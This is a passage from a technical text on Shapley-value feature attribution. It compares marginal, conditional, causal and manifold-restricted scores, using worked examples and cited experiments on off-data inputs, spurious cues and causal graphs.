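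Zhao and Hastie recount a case in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospitals' records, because they went straight to intensive care and received better treatment. A marginal attribution would correctly show that asthma lowers this model's predicted risk. But the model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care, because the hospital might deny that care to the patients whose survival had depended on it.

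A score of zero does not show that a model is harmless either. When Datta and colleagues left gender out of the logistic regression for arrests, its influence fell from 0.135 to 0, but their measure of disparity between men and women went from 0.298 to 0.301. The features correlated with gender produced about the same disparity without it.

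## Inputs that never occur in the data

To compute marginal scores, the software replaces some of the feature values in rows from the data. When features are correlated, the altered rows can combine values that rarely or never occur together. Training examples and test results provide little evidence of how a model behaves on these off-data inputs, so its outputs there are extrapolations, but they still affect the scores for ordinary inputs.

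*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives an example with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. For the input (2, 3, 6), the software may keep the 2 and the 3 and draw the third value from another row, say −1. No real row can contain 2, 3 and −1. Kumar and colleagues object that the model's output on such a row may not be relevant to explaining a real one. They argue this from examples, but other researchers have measured how much it matters.

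### Shuffled columns

The same objection applies to an older method, permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error increases. Shuffling a pregnancy column, for instance, produces records of pregnant men. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested the method on simulated data, where they knew how much each feature mattered.

They generated 2,000 examples with ten features, each between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of 0.9 in one version of the test. They trained linear models, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees), and repeated the simulation 50 times.

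When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them correctly. With the correlation, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked the first two features above the other three that had the same coefficient, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2.

A smaller simulation showed why. The target was now x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The training points lay near the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into the empty corners, where one feature is low and the other is high. A decision tree's prediction there is the average of some group of training points, which may come from either end of the diagonal, depending on how the tree divided the data. The forest's output in the corners therefore depends on x₂. Neural networks failed differently, in that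 the predictions of separately trained networks differed more the farther a point lay from the data.

The forest does use x₂ in the corners, so the importance score is accurate for the forest as a function. But it misleads someone who wants to know what drives the quantity itself, or what the forest does with ordinary inputs.

How much extrapolation matters depends on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reran the ten-feature test, and the correlation raised the importance of the first two features for the random forest but hardly changed it for the neural network. The paper also examined Shapley values on the Boston house-price data, where a linear regression with added terms for pairs of features predicted the test prices well (R² of about 0.92). For one entry, the regression predicted 6.0, compared with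 an average value of about 22.5, but the property-tax rate got a score of 448. The regression predicted about −1000 for one of the altered rows used to compute that score. Extrapolation had little effect overall for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either shuffling a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features, or training a new model without the feature and measuring how much accuracy falls. Both methods avoid extrapolation, but both can miss a Clever Hans predictor. Suppose every horse photo has a tag and no other photo does. Shuffling tags among the horse photos changes nothing, and a new model trained without the tag can be just as accurate by using the horse instead. Both methods then give the tag zero importance, even if the original model uses only the tag (f = t), because they measure what a feature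 adds to the information in the others.

The choice of method also affects what counts as an error. Hooker and Mentch judged the linear models to be right because their rankings matched the coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues treated conditional shuffling as the ground truth, which lowers the importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033. By that standard, even the linear model's ordinary permutation scores were too high.

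### Four models that agree on every photo

If half the photos in a collection have both a tag and a horse and the other half have neither, many different models will match each other's output on every photo. The table shows four of them. The model th outputs 1 only when both a tag and a horse are present, while max(t, h) outputs 1 when either is. The scores are for a photo with both, and each pair lists the tag's score first.

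| Model | Output for a tag without a horse | Output for a horse without a tag | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| th | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| max(t, h) | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

For th, setting the tag to 1 while drawing the horse from the data gives an average output of 0.5, the same as when neither input is set. The tag therefore adds 0 when it is set first and 0.5 when it is set second. For max(t, h), the tag adds 0.5 when it is set first and 0 when it is set second. Averaged over the two orders, the tag's contribution is 0.25 for both functions.

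All the differences between the marginal scores come from tags without horses and horses without tags, which conditional sampling never produces.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, see this as a weakness of marginal scores. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie, and here it consists of just two points. Since h − t is zero on every photo in the collection, adding any multiple of it to a model doesn't change the model's output on those photos. For example, adding ten times h − t to f = h gives f = 11h − 10t. This model also returns 1 for a photo with both a horse and a tag and 0 for a photo with neither, so a developer couldn't use the collection to tell which formula a model has. But the new model's marginal scores are −5 for the tag and 5.5 for the horse.

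A model's behaviour on off-data inputs can differ from its behaviour on real ones, so marginal scores may misdescribe how it treats real inputs.

But a horse without a tag is the input on which f = t fails. A spurious correlation may not hold where people use the model, so an input that never occurs in the training data may be common there. When the correlation is perfect, a method that ignores all such inputs cannot distinguish the Clever Hans predictor from the sound model. Someone who wants to know what a model will do with untagged horses has to run it on one. Kumar and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it "inherently misleading" to set some features of an input and then run a model trained on data with a particular distribution.

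Marginal sampling uses some combinations of feature values that are only missing from the dataset and others that are impossible, without distinguishing between them. Photos of untagged horses are easy to find elsewhere, but no future dataset will contain a row in which 2 times 3 is −1. A model's output on a combination can reveal a fault that will affect users only if that combination can occur.

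Even for realistic combinations, the scores contain less information than the model outputs used to compute them. The models th and max(t, h) have the same marginal scores, but th misses every horse without a tag, while max(t, h) labels every tagged photo as a horse. Running each model on one photo of each combination would reveal this difference.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two value functions as a "catch-22", because conditional scores have problems of their own. Adding a redundant feature, for example, changes them. If the table of photos gets a third column that repeats the tag, the conditional scores for all four models become one sixth for each column. The horse's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.17 although the output on every photo is the same, and the two tag columns together get twice as much credit as the horse.

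### When the explanation creates outliers

Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on a task where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In a normal example, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five features are close to 0 and the other fifteen are close to 1, or the reverse. Outliers made up 1% of the data, and an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found every one.

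The first five features make an example an outlier, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those features got the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

The errors arise because marginal sampling creates new outliers. Suppose an outlier has fifteen ordinary features near 1 and five unusual ones near 0, and the known features are ten of the ordinary ones. About half the background rows will supply values near 0 for the other ten features. The forest flags the resulting inputs, which are half ones and half zeros, as outliers before any of the five unusual features is known, so ordinary features get some of the credit.

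Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. However, the forest's output on the mixed inputs is arguably correct, since they are clearly outliers. The experiment shows that comparing an input with impossible ones can give a bad explanation even when the model's output on the impossible ones is sensible. It is an extreme case, because outlier detectors are designed to respond to unusual combinations.

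In a less unusual example, with real data, they trained a neural network to tell younger from older abalone, a kind of shellfish, using eight features, including three lengths and four weights. The lengths and weights are so closely correlated that mixing two animals' measurements often produces an implausible animal. They averaged each feature's scores for the correct answer over the data, which should show how much the feature contributes to accuracy. One feature's marginal average was strongly negative, as if the network would do better without it, whereas the conditional averages were positive.

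To compute conditional scores for data with many features, Frye and colleagues developed two methods:

- A generative model learns to fill in unknown features from the known ones. It can serve any number of models trained on the same data.
- A separate neural network learns to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. It needs about a tenth as many model runs, but developers have to train a new one for each model they explain.

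They measured how far v(S) was from the model's output on the complete input. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal sampling, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the separate network. Since the conditional mean minimises this error, the comparison shows only how well the new methods estimate conditional scores.

These methods also need a model to estimate the distribution of the missing features, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in this model carry over to the conditional scores.

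### Filling in parts of an image

Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. They kept some pixels of one digit and took the rest from other images, which produced scattered fragments that don't look like any digit. Their network classified 98% of real digits correctly, but its outputs on the mixtures were informative only when most of the original pixels remained. The marginal heatmaps were diffuse, while the conditional ones showed the pen strokes clearly.

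People who explain image models often hide whole regions instead of single pixels, and they must choose what to put there. A grey patch is simple and certainly removes a tag, but it also adds a uniform block with sharp edges that the model may respond to. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network, for instance, treated plain padding at the border as a sign of an aeroplane. Blurring a region or adding noise also produces an image unlike the training photos. A patch from another photo has natural colours and textures but may not match its surroundings.

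In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues used a generative model to fill the hidden region of an image with content that was plausible given the rest. They then searched for the regions whose replacement changed the classifier's output the most. They report that their heatmaps were more compact and relevant than those of earlier methods and had fewer artefacts.

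Generative infill is a form of conditional sampling, and it can therefore paint a spurious cue back in. In the original tag-and-horse collection, 80% of the horse photos have a tag. Suppose someone hides the tag on one of them, and an infill model that has learned this collection accurately fills the gap. It will draw a tag 80% of the time. For f = t, whose output on the original photo is 1, the estimated effect of hiding the tag depends on the filling:

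| What replaces the tag | Average output of f = t | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 0 | 1 |
| Same region of a random photo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Infill trained on this collection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Infill, if every horse photo had a tag | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the infill model restores the tag every time, so the heatmap would show nothing at the tag, although the classifier relies on it completely. The better the infill model has learned the spurious correlation, the more it hides this reliance. This assumes a perfect infill model, and a real one might draw a blurred or illegible tag that the classifier doesn't recognise.

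One way around the problem is to train the infill model on photos from elsewhere. If those photos have no tags, the model will probably fill the corner with grass or sky. This produces an image of a horse without a tag, which does not occur in the original collection but looks like an ordinary photo. The filled images are no longer guaranteed to resemble the training data, which is an advantage here. The method works only if the other photos lack tags, which is not certain for images from the internet because many sites stamp their names on photos. Inspecting a sample of the filled images would show whether the tag has returned.

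### Compromises

Several methods try to rely less on off-data inputs, or at least to show where a score depends on them.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses nearest-neighbour filling, which finds the training examples most similar to the input on the known features and copies their values for the unknown ones. This method needs no generative model, but it approximates conditional sampling and so also credits features the predictor doesn't use.

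Michiels and colleagues acknowledge the objection to off-data inputs but argue that interventions are still useful, for example to detect bias. Their decomposition splits each conditional score into an interventional part and a dependence part. When tags and horses are perfectly correlated, the tag's conditional score is 0.25 for both f = t and f = h. The score is entirely interventional for f = t and entirely due to dependence for f = h. The decomposition therefore separates the two models, but only by running them on a tag without a horse.

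Another idea, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the scores then explain this product instead of the model. In their example, two independent features have standard normal distributions, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. All the attribution therefore goes to x₂, and x₁ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

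Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which runs the model only on inputs inside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

When the inputs are separate variables from the true features, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument, the software can compute this in three steps:

1. Make the altered rows as in marginal sampling.
2. Discard those that fall outside Z.
3. Average the model's outputs on the rest.

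The region Z can be the set of points where the data's density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that contains a given share of the data. In practice, another model usually has to estimate it. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however differently the models behave elsewhere, a guarantee that marginal scores lack.

The researchers tested ManifoldShap with two features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only one of them. They explained the model's output at 500 points and counted how often the unused feature got the larger absolute score. This happened at none of the points with marginal scores, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional scores. They then changed the model so that it also used the other feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. That feature now got the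 larger score at more than half of the points with marginal scores and about 10% with ManifoldShap.

In the second comparison, any credit for the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data counts as an error. But the changed model does use the other feature on those inputs, and someone looking for a Clever Hans predictor might want to know that.

The smaller Z is, the further ManifoldShap's scores can move from the marginal ones. In the original tag-and-horse collection, photos with both and photos with neither each have a probability of 0.4, and the two mismatched combinations each have 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 keeps all four combinations, so f = h gets the marginal scores of 0 for the tag and 0.5 for the horse. A threshold of 0.2 removes the mismatched combinations, and both features get 0.25. This is worse than conditional sampling, which gave the tag 0.15. If the correlation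 is perfect and Z contains only combinations that occur in the data, ManifoldShap gives both features 0.25 for all four models in the earlier table.

Speed is a further obstacle. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value for tasks such as fraud detection. It left out manifold-restricted and causal versions because they need generative models or assumptions that often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

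Taufiq and colleagues allow Z to be any region of interest, so an auditor could include untagged horses and exclude impossible mixtures. But the auditor cannot tell the two apart using a density estimated from the collection, because both kinds of input have zero density when the correlation is perfect. The auditor has to know that the model will be used on untagged horses, or already suspect that it relies on the tag.

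## Causal Shapley values when features affect one another

Marginal sampling can put a January date and a July temperature in the same row. Such a row is unlikely and ignores the effect of the season on the weather. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that an explanation should include such effects, so setting one feature should also change any feature it causes in the world.

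Causal Shapley values use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention changes the features themselves, and the remaining features respond as they would in the world. Janzing and colleagues used the same formula, but they applied the do-operator to the program's inputs, which do not affect one another.

Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature, and the prediction to explain is for a winter day at 13 °C. To find v({season}), the software sets the season to winter and draws temperatures from winter days. To find v({temperature}), it sets the temperature to 13 °C and draws seasons from the whole year, because changing the temperature does not change the season. For v({temperature}), conditional sampling would draw mostly seasons in which 13 °C is common, as if the temperature could affect the season. Marginal sampling would draw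 the missing feature from the whole year in both cases.

### Direct and indirect effects

When feature i joins the known features S, let U be the features that remain unknown. The resulting change in v has two parts.

- The direct effect is E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_U) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_U) | do(X_S = x_S)]. It replaces the random Xᵢ with its actual value and leaves the distribution of the unknown features alone.
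- The indirect effect is E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_U) | do(X_S = x_S, Xᵢ = xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_U) | do(X_S = x_S)]. It updates the distribution of the unknown features to include their response to Xᵢ.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total change in v because the term they share cancels. Averaging each effect over all orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect score. Michiels and colleagues' decomposition of conditional scores has the same form, but its dependence part includes every correlation, whereas the indirect effect includes only what Xᵢ causes.

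Marginal sampling draws the unknown features from the same distribution whatever the known values are, so the indirect effect is zero and marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that this leaves out root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features.

### One correlation, four causal graphs

Heskes and colleagues consider the model f = βx₂, which has two features but uses only the second. Both features have mean 0, and E[X₂ | x₁] = αx₁. With α = 0.8, β = 1 and x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.

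If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 1 raises the mean of X₂ to 0.8, so v({1}) = 0.8. Setting X₂ to 1 fixes the output at 1, so v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are both 1. X₁ adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.4. X₂ adds 1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its score is 0.6. All of X₁'s score comes from its indirect effect through X₂, while X₂'s score is entirely direct.

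The same data could come from other graphs. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* describes how the scores depend on the graph, and the table applies those patterns to this case. Each pair lists the score of X₁ first. The last column gives asymmetric scores, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
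|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| X₁ ← X₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| X₁ ← Z → X₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ affect each other | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Marginal and conditional scores do not change from row to row because they depend only on the model and the joint distribution, but causal scores also depend on the graph. When Z causes both features, setting X₁ does not change X₂, so the causal scores equal the marginal ones. Conditional sampling still attributes some of the output to X₁ through the backdoor path.

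Causal and conditional scores agree in the top row only because the model uses the effect, not the cause. If the model were f = x₁ and the correlation were 0.8 in both directions, conditional sampling would give 0.6 to X₁ and 0.4 to X₂. The causal scores would be 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, since changing X₂ does not change X₁.

### Two days at the same temperature

Causal scores can differ between two days on which the model receives the same temperature. Let X₁ be the season, with −1 for winter and 1 for summer, and let X₂ be the temperature. Keep the model f = x₂. On a day of average temperature, x₂ is 0, and both marginal scores are 0 in either season. The causal scores in winter are −0.4 for the season and 0.4 for the temperature, because the day is warm for winter. In summer the signs reverse.

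Heskes and colleagues found a similar difference in bike rental data from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees on the long-term trend, two variables for the time of year, and four for the weather. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and were mostly for temperature. The causal scores were split between season and temperature and differed between the days, because 13 °C is cool for October in Washington and warm for December.

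They prefer the causal explanation because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. This is plausible, but they did not test the explanations on users, and they call for studies that do. Marginal sampling can also make part of this comparison. If the background sample were other December days, the temperature would get credit for being unusually high, but the season would get almost none because every background row would have nearly the same date.

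### When marginal sampling is enough

Janzing and colleagues answered this objection before Heskes and colleagues published it, by distinguishing the program's inputs from the features in the world. Typing "summer" into the program does not change the temperature value it receives. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge the distinction but choose not to make it, because they want to include causal relationships in the world.

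Both choices are consistent, but they measure different things. Unlike a marginal score, a causal score depends on how the features affect one another, which nobody can find out from the program alone. In the example, the season gets a causal score of 0.4 although the program ignores it, so a nonzero causal score does not show that a model uses a feature. Splitting the causal score into direct and indirect effects helps, because the season's direct score is 0.

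In the photo example, the archive affects both tags and horses, and neither affects the other, so causal Shapley values, like marginal ones, give the tag 0 for f = h and 0.5 for f = t. Marginal sampling fully handles a backdoor path when the listed features correlate only through causes that are not on the list. It is also enough for an unused feature that correlates with a used one because the used one causes it, as in the table's X₁ ← X₂.

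Marginal sampling is incomplete when someone wants to know the effect of changing a feature in the world and that feature affects another one that the model uses. The path X₁ → X₂ → output starts with an arrow out of X₁, so it is not a backdoor path, but marginal sampling removes its contribution along with any confounding. Conditional sampling keeps both, while causal Shapley values keep the causal path's contribution and remove the confounding.

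Adding the archive as a feature shows how this affects an audit. Suppose an archive photo has a tag and a horse, and the model is f = t. Setting the source to the archive raises the chance of a tag from 0.5 to 0.9. The causal scores are then 0.2 for the archive, 0.3 for the tag and 0 for the horse, while marginal sampling gives the tag the full 0.5. The causal scores help show where the cue came from, but the tag's score alone understates how much the model relies on the tag.

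### Putting causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019 as another way to use causal knowledge. These average over only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the bike example, the season always comes before the temperature, so the season gets 0.8 and the temperature 0.2.

Frye, Rowat and Feige combined these orders with conditional sampling. This works in a simple chain but does not remove confounding. If X₁ and X₂ share a hidden cause, neither has to come first, so the method averages over both orders and credits X₁ with 0.4 for an output it does not affect. Heskes and colleagues show that one can use the do-operator with the same restricted orders, which brings this score to zero.

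Restricting the orders violates Shapley's symmetry property, so features that are interchangeable in v can get different scores. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the output to explain is 1. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole 0.5, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25.

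If someone adds an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero, the data and the model don't change, but X₁ must now come first. The asymmetric score of X₁ falls to 0, and that of X₂ rises to 0.5. The causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

The jump persists even when the arrow has a small effect. If the features match in 55% of cases, the asymmetric causal scores for the input (0, 0) are 0 and −0.45, whereas the ordinary causal scores are −0.25 and −0.2. As the effect shrinks, only the ordinary scores approach equality. Heskes and colleagues saw the same behaviour in neural networks trained on 100 examples at a time.

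They still consider asymmetric scores reasonable when there is a clear order in time and the user wants the root cause. They also tried both versions on a model that detects dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The features depended on one another only weakly, so marginal and causal scores were similar. Asymmetric scores put more weight on APOE4, a genetic risk factor that precedes the protein measurements in their graph.

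### What someone has to know about the world

If the whole causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders, the software can compute the effect of an intervention. It fixes the known features and draws each unknown one, in causal order, from its distribution given its direct causes. People rarely know the whole graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial order, which sorts the features into groups. In the bike data, they put the trend first, the time of year next and the weather last.

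Someone also has to say why the features within a group are correlated:

- If a hidden common cause explains the correlation, setting one feature leaves the others in the group unchanged.
- If the features affect one another, setting one changes the distribution of the others.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases of this method, and both arise when all the features are in one group. The method gives marginal values if a hidden common cause is assumed to explain the correlations between them, and conditional values if the features are assumed to influence one another. For obesity and sleep apnoea, Heskes and colleagues consider both a shared genetic cause and influence in each direction. The correlation between the two conditions is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

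When a hidden cause links several unknown features, their formula requires a joint draw, but the pseudocode in their supplement draws the features independently. This destroys correlations that the intervention should leave intact, which matters for nonlinear models. Marginal sampling avoids this problem by drawing whole rows.

A hidden confounder is harder to handle when one feature also affects the other. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ and an unrecorded variable affects both. Of the slope of 0.8 in the earlier example, 0.5 might be causal and 0.3 due to confounding. The causal scores would then be 0.25 and 0.75, instead of the 0.4 and 0.6 they would be if the whole slope were causal. The data look the same in both cases, so no amount of data on these two features can determine the scores.

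A causal effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables are enough to determine it. Identifiability is not a problem for the marginal score, because computing it requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another. When the graph is uncertain, researchers can at least check how much the scores depend on it. Bucur cites a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions in the United States that considered three plausible partial graphs.

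### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values, which can explain the outcome in the world as well as the output of a program. Their value function is

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

where Y is the target variable in the causal graph. If Y is a customer's decision to cancel a video subscription, for example, the scores divide the expected outcome among causes such as discounts, advertising and sales calls. Jung and colleagues take a causal graph and samples of data as input, and their paper gives conditions under which one can estimate the scores without an experiment.

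Replacing f(X) with Y can completely change a feature's score. In the earlier pneumonia example, a patient's temperature affects the model's output but not the disease, so its do-Shapley value for the disease is zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds a similar difference for a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that a model uses to remove noise from another feature. Causal Shapley values gave the suppressor a negative score. The paper calls this score false, which is correct only if the score is read as a claim about the label, because the model does respond to the suppressor.

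Estimating do-Shapley values is difficult because each set of features requires its own intervention. The usual approach is to rewrite each causal effect as an estimand, a formula that contains only ordinary probabilities, and then estimate every term in it. With 20 features, there can be more than a million such effects.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, train one model of the whole causal system instead. The user supplies the graph, and the software fits an equation for each variable so that the system reproduces the observed data. To estimate an intervention, it replaces the equations for the chosen variables with fixed values and simulates the rest. If the effect is identifiable, the learned equations need not match the real ones, because every system with the right graph and the right distribution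 gives the same answer.

In their example, salary depends on age, education and seniority. Setting a person's education should change their expected seniority but not their age. Marginal sampling changes neither, conditional sampling changes both, and the simulated system changes only seniority.

Parafita and colleagues also save time by skipping redundant interventions. If the season affects bike rentals only through the temperature, setting both has the same effect as setting the temperature alone, so the software can reuse the result. They report a substantial speed-up with negligible overhead, though the number of interventions can still grow exponentially. They also apply the method to two real datasets.

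Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, take this further by grouping all the sets that must have the same value. In a chain of 20 features leading to the outcome, a set's value depends only on the feature in it nearest the outcome. The roughly one million sets therefore have only 21 different values, including the one for the empty set. Their algorithm finds the groups from the graph and computes exact scores from one value per group. For denser graphs, the number of groups can still be as large as the number of sets.

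Witter and colleagues also prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination of features. With 20 features, this means checking 20 interventions instead of about a million. The check does not test whether the causal graph is right, and a wrong graph can produce scores that are exact for the wrong causal system.

Parafita and colleagues' method also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability. This assumption fails if every horse photo has a tag and no other photo does. No causal system learned from that collection alone can show how people would label an untagged horse.

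### Interventions on single arrows

Causal Shapley values have a further problem when one feature passes on the influence of another. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and the model is f = x₂, each feature gets half the credit, although X₂ adds nothing of its own. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) makes this criticism and proposes separating what each variable adds from what it inherits, by attributing the uncertainty in a target to the independent noise that enters at each variable.

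Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, address the problem for individual predictions. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on arrows instead of features. Setting the arrow from season to temperature makes the temperature respond as if it were winter, while the model can still receive another season as its direct input. The calculation has three steps:

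1. List all the arrows between features and from the features to the output.
2. Set the arrows one at a time, with the arrows into a feature always before the arrows out of it, and average each arrow's contribution over all such orders.
3. Add up the scores of the arrows that leave each feature.

When X₂ copies X₁, this gives all the credit to X₁, because setting the arrow X₁ → X₂ already determines the output.

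In Sun and colleagues' worked example, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise from the same range. The output is the larger of the two features, and the input to explain is (1, 2). They report that ordinary causal Shapley values assign 0.75 to X₁ and 1.25 to X₂, while DAG-SHAP assigns 1.5 and 0.5. They conclude that X₁ should rank higher, as it does under DAG-SHAP.

However, the calculation sets the output to 0 when nothing is known but averages over random noise when something is. Starting from the average output, which is 1, gives 0.25 and 0.75 for ordinary causal scores and 0.5 for each feature with DAG-SHAP. The equal split makes sense because the output is always X₁ plus the noise, and each is 0.5 above its mean. DAG-SHAP separates the two contributions, but the higher rank of X₁ comes from the inconsistent starting point.

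Because DAG-SHAP restricts the order of the arrows, adding a link of zero strength can also change its scores. In the XOR example, adding a zero-strength arrow from X₁ to X₂ leaves three valid orders, and in two of them the arrow from X₂ to the output comes after the arrow from X₁ to the output. The scores change from 0.25 each to about 0.17 for X₁ and 0.33 for X₂. This change is smaller than with asymmetric Shapley values but has the same cause.

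Sun and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and two real datasets. For a neural network that predicted income from census data, the average error was 0.12 for DAG-SHAP, 0.21 for causal Shapley values and 0.29 for marginal ones. They built the benchmark by splitting features into copies, each with one outgoing arrow, and calculating asymmetric causal scores for the copies. This treats arrows separately, much as DAG-SHAP does, so the comparison favours DAG-SHAP. The results mainly show that the approximation works, and give little reason to prefer this definition of credit to another.

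### Keeping the rest of the case fixed

An intervention on a feature averages over many possible cases, even when the aim is to explain one. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) propose counterfactual Shapley values, which start from that one case. The method replaces the values of some variables with those from a randomly chosen case and lets the variables that depend on them change accordingly. Everything else about the original case stays the same, including unrecorded conditions. The fall in the outcome is the joint effect of the replaced variables, and Shapley's average divides it among them.

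Lee and colleagues tested the idea on images of coloured digits in which hue correlated strongly with the digit. They trained one classifier on the coloured images and another on greyscale versions. Low digits had little colour, and zeros were completely white, so hue could not affect either classifier's output for a zero.

Conditional scores were the same for both classifiers, so they did not show which one used hue. Interventional scores for hue were zero for the greyscale classifier, but for the colour classifier they gave hue credit even on the digit 0, which is white, because they average over other images, including ones with coloured digits. Counterfactual scores keep the white digit's lack of colour fixed, and their range for the digit 0 included a score of zero.

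They also trained two classifiers to detect open mouths in photos of celebrities. Smiling and having an open mouth are correlated, so for one classifier they reweighted the training photos to remove the correlation. They examined 20 photos for each combination of smiling or not and mouth open or closed. The signs of the counterfactual scores for smiling differed significantly between the classifiers, while the signs of the other two kinds of score generally did not. The researchers judged the scores against what they expected from each classifier's training. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not directly measure the effect of a smile.

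Counterfactual scores are also harder to estimate than interventional ones, because a counterfactual depends on unrecorded details of a single case, and even a perfect experiment shows only what happens across many cases. For the coloured digits, Lee and colleagues could therefore calculate only upper and lower bounds on the scores. They expect estimation and computation to become harder in larger systems.

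## Explaining the model or explaining the data

Marginal and conditional sampling can give different scores for the same output, and researchers dispute which is correct. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a particular program behaves needs scores that are true to the model, which marginal sampling provides. Conditional sampling can be better for using a model to learn about the world, because that requires scores that are true to the data. The researchers ran one experiment for each purpose.

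### Lowering an applicant's predicted risk

For the first purpose, they used data from LendingClub, a website where people lend money to one another, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal Shapley value and again by conditional Shapley value. They then followed each ranking, resetting up to ten features to their average values one at a time. After each reset they recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its features. Resetting features in the marginal order lowered the predicted risk much more than resetting them in the conditional order.

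The linear example from the section on conditional sampling shows why. For f = 10x₂ + x₃, with all means 0 and every feature equal to 1, conditional sampling gave scores of 4 to the unused x₁, 6 to x₂ and 1 to x₃. The marginal scores are 0, 10 and 1. Resetting the two features with the highest marginal scores lowers the output by 11, while resetting the two with the highest conditional scores lowers it by 10, because one of them is x₁.

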